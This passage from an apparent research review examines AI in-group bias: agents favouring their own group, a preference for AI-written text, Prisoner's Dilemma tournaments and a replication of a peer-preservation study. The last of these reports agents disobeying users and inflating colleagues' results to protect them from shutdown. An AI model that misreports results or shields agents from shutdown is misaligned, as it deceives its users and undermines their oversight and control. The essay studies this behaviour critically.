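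According to the instructions, each agent's result would depend on how others allocated points, so an agent could have treated favouritism as its contribution to an arrangement that benefits every group member. But the choices were anonymous, so nobody could repay an agent individually.

When Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared. The average choice was then within about 0.2 of a column of the choices between two pupils of the same group. The researchers think models learn both the general human tendency to favour their own group and a separate norm of treating people fairly, which takes effect only if the agent believes it is dealing with a person.

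To test this, they led agents to doubt that the humans were real, and the bias returned. In some versions of the experiment it shifted choices by only about half a column, and in others it was as strong as the bias against other agents. A simple safeguard restored even-handed choices. The practical risk is therefore more that agents might fail to recognise a human than that they dislike humans. Someone who deals with an agent through a website may have no way to prove that she is human.

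The experiment is a poor test of whether AI agents count other AIs as their group, because the agents were playing human schoolchildren and had no obvious reason to see "humans" as outsiders. That word may also have made the purpose of the experiment easy to guess, since developers train models to be fair to humans. The evidence comes from a single model that is long out of date.

### Preferring text that an AI wrote

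Models can also disadvantage people when nobody has assigned groups. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own descriptions of the same items. The same models then chose between the human and model descriptions of each item, for example by recommending one of two advertisements for the same product. They saw every pair in both orders.

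The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time. Human research assistants, who did not know which text was which, chose them 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). For film summaries by the older GPT-3.5 there was almost no gap (56% against 57%). The comparison with people is rough, since only 13 assistants took part and about six judged each kind of item.

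Some models also tended to choose whichever text came first, which can hide a strong preference. If a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI's text in 90% of the remaining cases, it will choose the AI's text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected with no preference.

This could be an intergroup bias, but there are other explanations. Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody told the models who had written each text, so their choices may not reflect recognition of an AI author. Laurito and colleagues themselves suggest that human writing may contain traces of the writer's race, class or nationality that models are biased against, and that AI-written text lacks these traces.

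*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the same data that gives evidence against models being loyal to their own text. The analysis adjusted for how attractive each writer's text was to all the models and how much each model liked AI text in general. Across 21,828 choices, models picked their own text only about 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a margin of error from −0.8 to +4.6. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a true preference of 5 points. GPT-4's product descriptions were popular with every model, including models from competing companies.

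This does not rule out a loyalty to AIs in general, but familiarity is a simpler explanation. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges give higher marks to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. AI-written text is probably more predictable to a language model than most human prose. If so, the preference resembles the way people come to like what they often encounter, except that here humans are the unfamiliar group.

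People could lose out even if the models don't sort humans and AIs into sides. Laurito and colleagues expect that people who cannot afford a good AI writing assistant will have their job applications and offers rejected more often. If AI agents one day trade for themselves, the same preference for AI-written text could lead them to deal mainly with one another. They would then depend less on people and have one less reason to treat them well.

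### Cooperating, retaliating and forgiving

Repeated games come closer to the theory of interdependence because a player's earnings depend on keeping a partner willing to cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models played each other and simple programs such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player nothing.

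The researchers told the models how likely the game was to end after each round. That probability determines whether cooperating or defecting earns more. Against a partner who responds to one defection by defecting in every later round, a player who always cooperates earns 3 a round, while one who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The table shows the expected totals, ignoring the 30-round limit, and the share of moves in which two models cooperated.

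| Chance that the game ends after each round | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini cooperated when cooperation was advantageous and almost stopped when it wasn't, while OpenAI's model cooperated most when cooperation was least advantageous. In that tournament, models and programs that scored below average had fewer copies in the next stage, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of the five stages.

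Gemini and GPT-4o mini both cooperated conditionally in the longer games. After a round in which both players had cooperated, each model did so again about 99% of the time. When the chance of the game ending was 10%, Gemini cooperated again after 3% of betrayals and GPT-4o mini after 16%. In a tournament that added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and had fewer simple programs, Claude cooperated after 63% of betrayals, GPT-4o mini after 47% and Gemini after 9%.

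GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in the short games, and its written reasons suggest that this was more like a misjudgement than concern for the other player. In one case it noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated because doing so "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds", even though further rounds were unlikely. The "Big Mistake Hypothesis" is a similar claim about people's generosity to strangers. But written reasons are not a reliable guide to what produced a decision, and the researchers' sample included only ten of the model's explanations from that tournament.

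Every short game was short from its first round, so there was no earlier relationship for the cooperation to outlast. The models also did not remember previous opponents, so a good partner could not have made them kinder to anyone else. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their own score, and none of the opponents was human. They ran each tournament only once, with small models that newer ones have since surpassed.

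### Shielding a colleague with a good record

Experiments have since placed newer models in office-like settings where the agent's colleague has something to lose. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported that all eight models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed their user to protect another AI model. Other researchers repeated part of that work in 2026 with five of the models. They also examined how a colleague's past conduct affected the result and whether humans received the same protection.

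In the experiments, an agent had a task that would lead to a colleague's shutdown if done honestly. Before or during the task, the agent could read a record of how the two had worked together. The record described the colleague as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers counted how often the agent shielded the colleague, for example by reporting better results than the colleague's work deserved.

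Agents shielded well-rated colleagues more often than badly rated ones in most scenarios, but they sometimes shielded badly rated ones too. The effect had the same direction as in the original study, but its size was less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

The researchers then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and left the record unchanged. They found no significant difference in any of the four models they tested this way. The agents' reports showed that they took the employee to be human, so confusion about who was at risk does not explain the result. Unlike Wang and colleagues' pupils, these models faced a real difference between an AI and a human, and they showed no sign of being more loyal to the AI.

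It is less certain whether a good record helps humans as much as it helps AIs. The researchers compared human and AI colleagues at all three levels of trust. Shielding of AI colleagues increased with trust and the results for humans were similar, so the record probably mattered for humans too. But that conclusion rests on the lack of a significant difference between human and AI colleagues, and the samples were small. If each condition had 50 runs, as in most of the replication, and a model shielded AI colleagues half the time, the rate for humans would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The comparison could therefore miss a moderately weaker effect for humans.

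The agents broke their instructions to help colleagues, which looks like loyalty, but they may have judged that helping was best for the company. If a colleague has performed well for a year, one bad result may be a fluke, and the company might regret dismissing it. An agent could protect such a colleague for that reason without valuing it at all. This explanation works less well for badly rated colleagues, whom agents protected less often but still protected.

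With more reasoning before acting, Gemini 3 Flash shielded colleagues more, while GPT-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 shielded them less. In the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models generally shielded colleagues more than larger ones. If a settled concern for colleagues explained all these results, shielding would probably vary less between models and change in a more consistent direction.

Some models, notably two versions of Claude, sometimes refused the task openly, objecting that shutting down the colleague would be unethical. Open refusal and secret shielding could both come from concern for the colleague, but secret shielding deceives the people who rely on the agent and takes the decision away from the user. After an open refusal, the user can still give the job to someone else.

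### What a written record leaves out

In the shielding experiments, researchers wrote the "history" between two colleagues, and no cooperation had taken place. The agent's response shows how it uses such information, as with the assistant's notes about Maria the baker, but not how a year of working with the colleague would have changed it.

The trust score of 9.5 in the record also indicates both that the colleague is good to work with and that it has been good to this particular agent. To separate these, contact researchers could give some agents a record of equally good cooperation between the colleague and a third party. If those agents shielded the colleague just as often, they would be responding to its reputation, whereas if they shielded it less, the supposed relationship would matter in its own right.

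A model may also be acting out a role. Language models learn from stories in which pupils stick up for their classmates and decent employees protect a friend from a heartless company, and an agent placed in such a scene may continue it as the stories usually go. The schoolchildren in Wang and colleagues' experiment are the clearest case, because the researchers wrote the characters. In the repeated games, the model was in effect a player whose task was to win.

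An agent that shields a colleague because a loyal character would do so has still disobeyed its user, so the behaviour is not harmless. The source of the concern does affect predictions, because concern that belongs to the model should survive a change of role, while concern that belongs to a character might vanish when the instructions describe a ruthless auditor instead of a friendly co-worker. Researchers could test this by running the same task under several roles and measuring how much of the shielding remains. A model that recognised the experiment as a test might behave as it expected its developers to want, which would make the results harder to interpret.

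A more basic problem is that it is hard to identify anything the agents in these experiments lost by helping anyone. Wang and colleagues' pupils gave away points they could not have kept. A model choosing between two advertisements gives up nothing of its own. An agent that shields a colleague risks its user's disapproval if anyone finds out, but any other loss falls on the company. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma did give up points, but points matter to a model only as far as its instructions or training have made them matter.

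### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether cooperating with some humans changes how a language model treats other humans, or whether a model that has worked with people for a long time still helps them once they have nothing left to offer. The answers to these two questions would bear most directly on whether interdependence could widen an AI's concern. Researchers have studied at least the first question many times in humans.

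The experiment would have to change the model itself, not only its notes. Researchers could train one copy of a model on months of joint projects with the staff of one hospital, and a second copy on the same projects with computer programs as partners. Both copies would then work on an unrelated task with a budget of 100 units of computing, where each unit spent on anything else lowered their score. During the task, people would ask them for help that took varying amounts of computing.

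Suppose the copy trained with programs gives up at most 2 units, whoever asks. If the copy trained with people gives up 10 for a former partner but only 2 for a stranger, working with people has made it more willing to help only the people it worked with. If it also gives up 10 for staff at a different hospital, the effect has spread to a wider group, and if it gives up 10 for anyone, the effect has spread to people in general. If it gives up 2 in every case, it treated its partners well only while the projects lasted.

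Comparing the copies would address some of the objections to existing studies. Both would have learnt the same stories about loyal colleagues and would be about equally likely to suspect a test, so neither the stories nor the suspicion could easily explain a difference between them. But training could have taught the first copy only that helping hospital staff earns a reward. To check this, researchers could give it a chance to help in a way its training never covered, such as warning a former partner about a fault in her car. If it had only learnt to help with hospital projects, it would have little reason to mention the car.
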